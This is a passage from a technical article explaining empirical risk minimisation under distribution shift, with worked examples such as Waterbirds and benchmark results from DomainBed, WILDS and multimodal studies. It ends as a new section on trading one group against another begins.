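# Empirical risk minimisation under distribution shift and unequal subgroup performance

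## What empirical risk minimisation is and what it assumes

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way of fitting a predictive model to data. Among the models under consideration, it picks the one with the lowest average loss over the training examples, each counted equally. The principle belongs to statistical learning theory, which dates from the late 1960s, but it covers much older methods. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* lists least squares and maximum likelihood as instances of it. Most supervised training of neural networks today is also ERM.

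The case for ERM assumes that the examples a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training examples. This assumption often fails. A hospital may run a tumour detector on slides that its laboratory stains differently from those in the training data, or a comment filter may process far more posts about a religious minority than its training data contained. Any such difference between training and use is a distribution shift. Researchers have proposed many training methods to handle distribution shift, and they use ERM as the baseline for comparison.

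### The objective

A model $f$ takes an input $x$ and predicts its label $y$. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the prediction is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Neural networks usually train on cross-entropy because, unlike the 0-1 loss, it has a useful gradient. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

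The population risk of $f$ under a distribution $P$ is its expected loss:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

With the 0-1 loss this is just the error rate. Nobody can compute it, since $P$ is unknown. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the same average taken over the $n$ training examples, and ERM minimises that over a set of models $F$ (for instance, every setting of the weights of some network):

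$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_{f \in F} \hat R(f)$$

The formula uses only each example's input and label. If an example also has an attribute, such as the hospital it came from or the sex of the person in the photograph, that attribute does not affect the example's weight.

### Waterbirds, the running example

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset that makes the consequences easy to see. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) and land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, they put 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background and 5% on the other. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups, one for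 each pairing of label and background.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

(Some later papers print these counts with the bird and background names both exchanged, among them Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The 56 images are waterbirds on land.)

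The bird is a core feature, meaning that it indicates the label in every group. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it indicates the label in most of the training data but not in every group. A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) right, but gets every image in the two small groups wrong.

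In the validation and test sets, unlike the training set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight the group accuracies by the training proportions. Average accuracy on Waterbirds therefore depends on whether a paper uses this weighting. The background classifier scores 95% with the weighting and 50% without it.

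### Training a network in practice

There is no formula for the weights that minimise a deep network's loss, so practitioners go downhill by gradient descent. A gradient over the whole training set would be slow to compute at each step, and they use a small random batch $B$ instead. With weights $\theta$ and a step size $\eta$ (the learning rate), one update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

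Every example is equally likely to land in a batch, so on average the batch gradient equals the gradient of $\hat R$. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image network, for 300 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128 images, starting from weights pretrained on other photographs. A batch of 128 contains one or two waterbirds on land on average, and more than a fifth of batches contain none.

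Two further methods limit how closely the network fits the training set. One, often called weight decay, adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to discourage large weights. The other, early stopping, ends training before the training loss has gone as low as it can.

Strictly speaking, a procedure that includes the penalty is no longer ERM. Vapnik put weight decay under a separate principle, structural risk minimisation, which trades off the empirical risk against the capacity of the set of models. In a test on handwritten and printed postal digits, a five-layer network that minimised only the empirical risk had an error rate of 5.1%. The same architecture had an error rate of 4.1% with a training method that included a special form of weight decay. Researchers now call both methods ERM, and use the name for any baseline that weights the examples equally, whatever other terms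 the loss contains.

Researchers choose the learning rate, the penalty, the batch size and the number of epochs, which gradient descent does not set, by trying several settings and keeping the one that scores best on held-out validation data. This step is known as model selection. Idrissi and colleagues gave ERM fifty random combinations per dataset, ran each five times, and kept the combination and epoch with the highest accuracy on the worst validation group. That criterion needs attribute labels on the validation set, even though training never uses them. In a results table, "ERM" therefore refers to both a loss and a selection rule, and the rule differs between papers.

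### The guarantee for a single distribution

For one model fixed in advance, the law of large numbers is enough to show that its average loss on many independent examples will be close to its risk. ERM, however, chooses the model after the data are in, and among very many models some will have a low training loss by luck. What one needs is for the two averages to be close for all the models at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, studied when this happens. Uniform convergence means that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

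$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{f\in F}\,|\hat R(f) - R(f)| > \varepsilon\Big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

Suppose the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ for every model in $F$, and let $f^*$ be the model in $F$ with the lowest risk. Then

$$R(\hat f) \;\le\; \hat R(\hat f) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \hat R(f^*) + \varepsilon \;\le\; R(f^*) + 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use uniform convergence. The middle step holds because $\hat f$ has the lowest empirical risk by definition. So the risk of $\hat f$ is within $2\varepsilon$ of the risk of the best model available.

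ERM is consistent if and only if the empirical risk converges uniformly to the true risk, in a one-sided sense. In *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) calls this the "key theorem" of the field and concludes that any analysis of ERM has to be a worst-case analysis. He means the worst model in the set under one distribution, not the worst group in the data.

How fast the gap closes depends on how flexible the set of models is. For independent samples, Georgia Tech's *A second look at the theory of generalization* bounds the probability of a gap above $\varepsilon$ by $4\,m(2n)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$, where $m(2n)$ is the largest number of different labellings that the classifiers can produce on any $2n$ points. The usual summary of flexibility is the VC dimension $h$, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers in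 $d$ dimensions it is $d+1$. In the version that Vapnik gives, with probability $1-\delta$ the true error of every classifier in the set is below its training error plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h) + 1) - \ln \delta}{n}}$$

With $h = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 0.25, so the bound is loose even with a hundred examples per unit of capacity. It is useless for an overparameterised network, one that can fit every training example. Such networks often still do well on new data from the same distribution, but this argument does not explain why.

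### The step that fails under shift

The bounds hold for any distribution, but they are less general than that suggests, because Vapnik's setting assumes a single distribution that is "fixed but unknown".

Now suppose the training examples come from $P_{\text{tr}}$ and the examples in use come from $P_{\text{te}}$, with risks $R_{\text{tr}}$ and $R_{\text{te}}$. The empirical risk converges to $R_{\text{tr}}$, so the chain of inequalities still holds for $R_{\text{tr}}$, and ERM still finds a nearly optimal model for the training distribution. Extending the result to use would require putting $R_{\text{te}}$ in the first and last steps, where the argument swaps empirical for population risk, but uniform convergence does not justify this substitution. The difference $R_{\text{te}}(\hat f) - R_{\text{tr}}(\hat f)$ comes from the change in distribution rather than from sampling, so more data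 from $P_{\text{tr}}$ would shrink $\varepsilon$ but would not remove that difference.

### Mixtures of groups

Without some restriction on $P_{\text{te}}$ there is little more to say, as a model cannot be ready for everything. A common restriction is that the data consist of groups, and that only the proportions of the groups change. In the notation of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, group $g$ has its own distribution $P_g$, a share $\alpha_g$ of the training data and a share $\beta_g$ of the test data:

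$$P_{\text{tr}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{te}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

The shares are non-negative and sum to one. On Waterbirds, $\alpha$ is 0.730 for landbirds on land, 0.220 for waterbirds on water, 0.038 for landbirds on water and 0.012 for waterbirds on land. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) also models the shift through changes in subgroup proportions. This is an idealisation, because a real change of setting may well alter the distribution within a group too, for example when a new camera photographs the same birds.

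If $R_g(f)$ is the risk of $f$ on group $g$, the training risk is $\sum_g \alpha_g R_g(f)$, the test risk is $\sum_g \beta_g R_g(f)$, and the difference between them is $\sum_g (\beta_g - \alpha_g) R_g(f)$. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, rewrite that difference as a product:

$$R_{\text{te}}(f) - R_{\text{tr}}(f) = d(\alpha,\beta)\,\big(\max_g R_g(f) - \min_g R_g(f)\big)\,A$$

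Here $d(\alpha,\beta) = \tfrac12\sum_g|\beta_g - \alpha_g|$ is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves from some groups to others. The middle factor is the gap in risk between the worst and best groups. $A$ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the shift is towards groups with higher risk.

If each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the data in use, the background classifier's error rate rises by 0.45, from 5% to 50%, because about 0.48 of the probability moves, the gap between groups is 1, and $A$ is about 0.94. A model with equal risk on every group would lose nothing under this or any other change in the group shares. When the risks differ, even a large shift can help if it moves towards the groups with lower risk.

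Usually nobody knows $\beta$ beforehand. One cautious response is to judge a model by the worst $\beta$ there could be, and this turns out to be simple:

$$\sup_{\beta}\sum_g \beta_g R_g(f) = \max_g R_g(f)$$

A weighted average of the group risks can never exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when $\beta$ puts all the weight on that group, which is permitted. The worst-case risk over all mixtures of the groups is therefore the risk on the worst group. Group DRO, one of the main alternatives to ERM, minimises this risk on the training data.

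The equality is why researchers in this field report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, compute the equivalent error as the highest share of wrong answers in any group. The background classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The measure is severe because a world made up entirely of waterbirds in forests counts as much as any other. It also depends on how the groups are defined, because a group's average can hide a failure within the group.

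### Unseen domains and changed proportions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, uses the same mixture notation to describe two different problems. The mixture components are domains, which are sources of data such as individual hospitals or wildlife cameras.

In the first problem, domain generalisation, none of the test domains appear in training. One WILDS dataset, Camelyon17, consists of patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a split in which the training images come from three of these hospitals and the test images from another. The usual aim is a low average error at the new hospital. In the second problem, subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but in a different proportion, and the usual aim is a low error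 on the domain where the model performs worst.

An unseen domain has a training share of $\alpha = 0$, so its risk does not appear in the training average, and reweighting the training examples cannot add it. Anything a model gets right there depends on the new domain resembling the training domains. Under subpopulation shift, each group's risk does appear in the average, though a group's weight may be only 0.012.

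The line between unseen domains and subpopulation shift is not sharp. Koh and colleagues note that some test domains do occur in training, but only very rarely, and some of their datasets deliberately combine both kinds of shift. In FMoW, a collection of satellite images, the test years all come after the training years (unseen domains), and models are scored on the world region where they perform worst (subpopulation shift).

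The older terms "covariate shift" and "label shift" describe changes in group shares poorly. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while the probability of each label given the input stays fixed. Under label shift, the labels change in frequency while the distribution of inputs within each label stays fixed. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) treats subpopulation shift as a case that neither assumption covers. On Waterbirds, the label shift assumption fails because the backgrounds behind each kind of bird change between training and test. The covariate shift assumption fails whenever the picture leaves some doubt about the bird, because the probability that a blurred shape over water is a waterbird depends on how often waterbirds appear over water in the data.

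### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Group shares can be uneven for different reasons. Yang and colleagues separate them by splitting the input into core features $x_c$ and an attribute $a$ and applying Bayes' theorem:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_c \mid y)}{P(x_c)} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_c)}{P(a \mid x_c)} \cdot P(y)$$

They assume that the first factor is the same in training and in use. The second factor captures any bias in the attribute, and the third captures any bias in class frequencies. This gives four basic kinds of shift, each of which occurs alone in at least one of the twelve datasets in their benchmark.

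| Kind of shift | Training data | Test data | Dataset with this kind alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The attribute goes with a particular label | It does not | MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
| Attribute imbalance | Some values of the attribute are much rarer than others | They are equally common | MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are much rarer than others | They are equally common | MIMICNotes (deaths, from clinical notes) |
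| Attributes absent from training | Some values never occur | They do occur | Living17 (images in 17 classes) |

The Waterbirds counts show the size of the attribute factor. Waterbirds make up 23% of all training images, but 85% of those with a water background and 1.6% of those with a land background. A model that learns these frequencies will rely heavily on the background. The background carries no information about the label in the test set, where each kind of bird is split evenly between backgrounds.

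The last row of the table doesn't fit well with the others, because a group that never occurs in training has $\alpha_g = 0$ and is therefore an unseen domain by the WILDS definition. Training methods that shift weight between groups have no examples from such a group to upweight.

Most datasets combine several kinds. Yang and colleagues find three in Waterbirds, all but the absent attributes. Three other datasets recur in this literature alongside it:

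- CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces, which the model sorts into blond and not blond; the attribute is sex, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, where the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither; the attribute is whether the second contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", and the smallest group is 1,521 pairs with such a word in which the second sentence does follow.
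- CivilComments consists of online comments, toxic or not, with marks for the mention of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White); Idrissi and colleagues count 269,038 for training, 11% of them toxic.

Researchers sometimes disagree about which kind of shift a dataset contains. Sagawa and colleagues chose MultiNLI as an example of spurious correlation. In its training data, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs. Yang and colleagues list the dataset only under attribute imbalance. Both descriptions have some basis, because the correlation is strong among pairs with a negation word, but only about 7% of pairs contain one.

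In CivilComments, one comment can mention several identities, so the groups can overlap. Koh and colleagues treat the eight identities separately, measure accuracy on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each one, and take the lowest result. To train group DRO, Idrissi and colleagues group comments by whether they mention any identity and whether they are toxic, which gives four groups that do not overlap.

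## Why the baseline is hard to beat on unseen domains

A developer who has data from several hospitals and wants a model for another one can use pooled ERM, which means merging the data, ignoring which hospital each example came from, and minimising the average loss. In large comparisons on images, methods designed specifically for unseen domains have gained little or nothing over pooled ERM. One likely reason is that the correct label for an image rarely depends on its domain. When the label does depend on the domain, pooled ERM is provably suboptimal, but so is any other method whose predictions ignore the domain.

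### Pooling and invariance

With $N$ training domains and $n_d$ examples from domain $d$, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, write pooled ERM as

$$\hat f_{\text{pool}} = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\ell(f(x_{di}),y_{di})$$

This version gives every domain the same total weight, so a hospital with many slides counts no more than one with few. If the domains are the same size, this is equivalent to weighting every example equally. Either way, the trained model receives only the input $x$, not the domain.

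A model trained on pooled domains may rely on spurious features. If one hospital supplies most of the tumours, its staining colour helps predict tumours in the training data but not at a new hospital. Several methods therefore look for invariant features, which behave the same way in every training domain and so may do the same in a new one. These methods treat the network as a featuriser $\phi$, which turns the input into features, followed by a classifier $w$.

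Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which a single linear classifier is optimal in every training domain at once:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_d R_d(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_d(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } d$$

In practice it adds a penalty to the ERM loss instead of enforcing the constraint exactly. The staining colour would fail this test, because the best weight for it differs between hospitals.

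Distribution-matching methods ignore the labels and compare the features across domains. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features. DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks) trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, and trains the featuriser to make those predictions fail. Matching can remove useful information. If one hospital has twice as many tumours as another, any feature that indicates tumours will have a different distribution there, and the penalty will suppress it. The variant C-DANN avoids this by matching the features separately for each label.

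### Results on DomainBed and WILDS

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) established pooled ERM as the baseline to beat. Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and rules for choosing hyperparameters, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed. The first version has nine algorithms and seven image datasets. In the PACS dataset, for example, the domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the held-out domain. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and held-out domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

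They chose among the settings in three ways. Training-domain validation uses held-out examples from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation leaves out each training domain in turn, trains on the others, and scores the model on the one left out. Test-domain validation uses examples from the hidden domain, which a developer would not have, so it serves only as a reference. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets in the first version.

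| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup (blends examples from different domains) | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MMD (another way to match features) | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, with domains as groups | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

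ERM does not have the highest average in any column, but no method beats its average by more than one point. The later conference version covers fourteen algorithms and reaches the same conclusion. Some differences on individual datasets are larger. With training-domain validation, Mixup beat ERM by 1.5 points on Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles), while group DRO trailed ERM by 7.5 points on DomainNet, the largest of the datasets.

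Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared their ERM with the best published results on four datasets, and it scored higher on all four, for example 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. This is weaker evidence for ERM, because they used a larger network than most earlier work, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. As they point out, competing methods might improve with the same techniques.

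Colored MNIST is the one dataset in DomainBed where the labelling rule changes between domains. It consists of handwritten digits in artificial colours, and the relation between colour and label differs by domain. With training-domain validation, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. With test-domain validation, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. So IRM can produce a better model, but validation on the training domains does not select it, presumably because colour still predicts the label well there. IRM's small lead over ERM in the last column of the table comes entirely from this dataset.

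DomainBed has few domains per dataset, and some of its shifts are artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created it, ask why anyone would expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, when collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier. WILDS partly addresses these problems with shifts from real applications and, in some datasets, many more domains. Koh and colleagues tested ERM, CORAL, IRM and group DRO on five datasets where every test domain is absent from training. The scores below are accuracies, except for iWildCam (macro F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight) and OGB-MolPCBA (average precision).

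| Dataset | New domains at test | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animal species) | Cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | Hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 (genetic changes in cells) | Experimental batches | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (properties of molecules) | Molecular scaffolds | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
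| GlobalWheat (wheat heads) | Places and times | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |

CORAL's score on iWildCam is the only one above ERM's. The Camelyon17 scores vary by six to eight points between repeated runs, so the order of the methods there means little. On RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA, however, ERM's lead over IRM and group DRO is far larger than the variation between runs. Koh and colleagues chose hyperparameters on validation domains that were also absent from training, so ERM's advantage does not depend on DomainBed's preferred selection rule. The clear exception in WILDS is CivilComments, where the test groups also appear in training and all three alternatives beat ERM.

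ERM still loses accuracy on new domains. On Camelyon17, its accuracy is 93.2% on held-out data from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the new hospital. On RxRx1, Koh and colleagues checked whether the test batches were simply harder. They added some data from those batches to the training set, and accuracy on the rest rose from 29.9% to 39.8%. A single model can therefore do much better on the new batches, but none of the four methods produces such a model from the original training domains.

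### Stronger baselines and stronger rivals

Later methods did beat the DomainBed baseline. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) lists their scores on the five DomainBed datasets that don't use artificial digits, all using ResNet-50. ERM averages 64.2%. SWAD, which averages the network's weights during training, reaches 66.9%, and combining it with CORAL adds only 0.4 points. MIRO, which keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network, reaches 65.9%, or 68.1% with SWAD. Most of this progress therefore came from controlling how the network moves away from its pretrained weights, which has little to do with invariance between domains.

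Teterwak and colleagues put similar techniques into the baseline itself. Their ERM++ still minimises the average loss over all domains, but they changed the training procedure in several ways:

- They train until accuracy on validation data from the training domains stops improving, then retrain on the training and validation data together.
- They average the weights over training and start from better pretrained weights.
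- They train the new final layer alone before they adjust the rest of the network.

ERM++ raised average accuracy from 64.2% to 68.9% with ResNet-50, and from 61.1% to 78.6% with ViT-B/16, a transformer network for images. The paper's abstract gives the gains as over 5% and over 15%. Adding MIRO to ERM++ raised accuracy by only another 0.5 points with ResNet-50.

Better tuning explains only part of these gains, because the pretrained weights also changed. With the usual ResNet-50 weights, ERM++ scores 67.6%, so most of that gain remains. Removing weight averaging has a larger effect, lowering the score to 65.9%. Pretraining matters far more with ViT-B, where the same procedure scores 65.3% from weights trained on ImageNet (about 1.4 million labelled photographs), 76.9% from CLIP (400 million images with captions from the web) and 78.6% from DINOv2 (142 million images without labels). These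 differences are much larger than any between the algorithms in DomainBed, so comparing methods means little unless they start from the same weights.

The most recent large comparison tests models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In May 2026, Dong, Li and colleagues published *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, which compares pooled ERM with eight specialised methods using 7,402 networks on 95 tasks. They chose settings by training-domain validation. The table gives some of their average accuracies on domains absent from training, except in the last column, which is for a model trained directly on the test domain.

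| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.63 | 66.60 | 75.22 |
| HAC: actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video, sound) | 68.93 | 70.95 | 92.81 |
| EPIC-Kitchens: actions in kitchens (video, sound, optical flow) | 63.02 | 68.09 | 74.54 |
| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 69.90 | 78.23 | 99.87 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM "marginal" and stress that no method wins everywhere. "Marginal" fits the first two rows of the table but not the last two. The table somewhat overstates the advantage of the specialised methods, because it shows the best of eight on each task. But one of the eight, MOOSA, beat ERM on average accuracy in all ten comparisons with several training domains, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. It trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another,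 and balances the influence of each kind. JAT, an adversarial method similar to DANN, also beat ERM in all ten, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. ERM's strong record on single images therefore does not fully carry over to multimodal data.

### When pooling is optimal

Under covariate shift, $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in every domain. The best possible classifier picks the most probable label for each input:

$$f^*(x) = \arg\max_y P(y\mid x)$$

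The classifier $f^*$ has the lowest error rate in every domain, so it also has the lowest average error over any mixture of domains, and using domain labels cannot improve on it. If the set of models contains $f^*$ and there is enough data, pooled ERM will find it, or a model that does equally well on the training distribution.

Both conditions matter. If the set of models is too small to contain $f^*$, ERM will fit the inputs that are common in training at the expense of rarer ones. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, will be most accurate where most of the data lie. ERM can also learn $f^*$ only for the kinds of input that occur in training. Networks with the same average loss on photographs can classify sketches very differently. How a network classifies sketches also depends on its architecture, its pretraining and the course of training, which may be why these made such a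 difference in ERM++.

An older theory bounds the error on a new domain by the training error plus a measure of the distance between the training and test distributions. In *DomainBed*'s terms, a small distance would justify training-domain validation. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* compares this theory with the results of many ERM models on three popular datasets and finds that it does not tightly explain them.

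Pooling has another advantage that does not require a fixed labelling rule. Suppose the training and test domains are random draws from one population of domains. The expected error on a new domain is then the error on the average distribution, which pooled ERM minimises. Zhu and colleagues show that the best classifier that uses only $x$ is the optimal classifier for this average distribution. IRM, CORAL and DANN also produce classifiers that use only $x$, so with many training domains, plenty of data and a flexible network, they cannot beat pooled ERM on average. They could still do better with the few training domains in DomainBed, or if the aim were to do well on the worst domain rather than on average.

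### When the labelling rule differs between domains

A small example with product reviews shows what changes when the same text has different labels in different domains. Two groups of reviewers, A and B, write equally many reviews. Every review says either "It does the job" or "It broke", and the model predicts whether the reviewer recommends the product.

Suppose first that reviewers in both groups recommend the product 90% of the time after writing "It does the job" and 10% of the time after writing "It broke". Group A mostly writes the first sentence and group B mostly the second, which is a covariate shift. The pooled model predicts a recommendation only after "It does the job". It is wrong 10% of the time in each group, and knowing the group would not reduce that error.

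Now suppose that both groups use the two sentences equally often, but group B is harder to please:

| Review | Recommended by group A | Recommended by group B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It does the job" | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| "It broke" | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The pooled model still predicts a recommendation after "It does the job", because 55% is more than half. Its error rate is 10% in group A but 45% in group B, or 27.5% overall. A model that also receives the group as input would predict no recommendation from group B. Its error rate would be 10% in group A and 15% in group B, or 12.5% overall. More reviews would not close this 15-point gap between the two models, because the pooled model is already the best possible from the text alone.

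Zhu and colleagues call this kind of change posterior drift. They compare pooled ERM with domain-informed ERM, which minimises the same average loss but gives the model some metadata $m$ about the domain as an extra input, both in training and in use. They prove that the best domain-informed classifier has a lower error rate than the best pooled one by at least

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

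Here $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the difference in probability between the most likely label and the next, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that two independent draws of the metadata, for the same input, lead to different best predictions. In the second version of the example, $\gamma$ is 0.6 (80% against 20% for group B after "It does the job"), and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, because half of the reviews use that sentence and two random draws come from different groups half of the time. The theorem therefore guarantees a gain of at least 7.5 points, and the actual gain is 15.

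For an unseen domain, the metadata must say something useful about a domain that the model has never met. The number of a new hospital would be no use, but a description of its equipment might be. Zhu and colleagues tested three kinds of metadata:

- **Annotators' profiles.** People rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale and often disagreed. With details such as each annotator's age and the region where they grew up, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 90.5%. IRM, CORAL and group DRO, which do not use the profiles, all scored between 48% and 49.1%.
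- **Other reviews by the same person.** On Amazon reviews from new reviewers, adding twenty of the reviewer's other texts raised accuracy in predicting the star rating from 72.2% to 73.4%.
- **Descriptions of image style.** On PACS, a short text such as "a pencil sketch" raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small DINOv2 network, but only from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large one.

The result for annotators is striking, but the Amazon result is probably a better guide to performance on new people. The PACS result is what the theory predicts when the labelling rule is fixed. A picture of a dog is labelled "dog" in any style, so the description can only help a model that is too limited to recognise the dog without it.

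### How often the rule changes in real data

Changes in the labelling rule seem to be common in tables of economic and traffic data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on data from one place or period and tested them on another. They divided each loss of accuracy into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different rule by reweighting both datasets towards inputs that are reasonably common in each. Once the inputs are matched, any remaining loss must come from the change in the rule.

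Liu and colleagues examined 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87.2% of them, a change in the rule linking inputs to labels accounted for more than half of the loss. (Their introduction gives 80%.) These figures describe severe failures in five datasets, and do not show how common such changes are elsewhere. Liu and colleagues expect such changes to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to choose the label, while a row in a table often omits important information.

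A case from Liu and colleagues shows how a missing feature can change the rule linking inputs to outcomes. Their model, which predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, lost 10.3 points of accuracy when they moved it from California to Puerto Rico, and 89% of the loss came from a change in the rule. The affected people were mostly graduates in fields such as management and education, where pay may depend on language skills. When Liu and colleagues added English proficiency as a feature, the loss fell to 2.1 points. The same feature brought no significant improvement in South Dakota.

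Changing the training algorithm helped much less. Liu and colleagues tested 22 algorithms, and the methods for imbalanced data and for fairness did no better than XGBoost, the ordinary tree-based model they were built on. Methods that optimise for the worst case did well in some settings and badly in others. Each experiment had only one source domain, so the experiments did not test pooling, but the results are consistent with the theory. Without information about the target, an algorithm cannot learn that the rule there is different.

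### Whether the unseen domains are really unseen

Nearly all of the image results above start from pretrained networks, and the pretraining data may already include the test domains. If a network was pretrained on millions of sketches from the web, a benchmark that tests it on sketches is not testing it on a new domain. ERM might then score well only because fine-tuning preserves what the network learned in pretraining.

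To check whether benchmark images appear in pretraining data, Teterwak and colleagues searched for 200 images from each benchmark in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images that they used as a stand-in. They found near-exact copies of 8% of the sampled images from Office-Home, 9% from PACS and 7.5% from DomainNet. They found no copies of the images from Terra Incognita (wildlife camera images), VLCS (ordinary photographs) or two WILDS datasets (satellite images and tumour slides).

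Without any training on the benchmark, CLIP similarly scores 96.1% on PACS but 23.1% on Terra Incognita and 19.7% on the satellite images. Dong and colleagues found the same contrast with a larger version of CLIP. It reached 91.08% on HAC, where the domains differ mainly in visual style, far above every method trained on the other domains. On EPIC-Kitchens it reached only 32.95%, against 59.78% for ERM with video and sound. High scores on the older benchmarks of visual style are therefore poor evidence that a model can handle a new domain.

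Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to remove the advantage. They trained CLIP to forget DomainNet, which lowered its accuracy on DomainNet's sketches from 57.9% to 45.5%, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. On 33 other datasets, its average accuracy fell from 45.5% before fine-tuning to 43.6% after, with the largest losses on the datasets least like ImageNet. The forgetting also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, so some of the weakness may reflect general damage to the network.

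Even so, DANN averaged 42.5% in this test, worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Son and colleagues' own method did better, at 48.6%. It trains the network to recognise image styles, partly using 4,096 synthetic images, and encourages invariance only at the final classification step. Pretraining has thus inflated the absolute scores, but it does not by itself explain why older invariance methods fail to beat ERM.

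To reduce the problem in future comparisons, Yu (2024) recommends in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* starting from self-supervised weights, which are trained without labels, and testing each model on several new domains. Testing on data unlike anything on the web is another check. The motor-fault task in Dong and colleagues' benchmark uses vibration and sound signals and a small four-layer network. On that task, ERM trailed the best specialised method by 8.3 points, its largest deficit in the benchmark.

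## How an average loss trades one group against another

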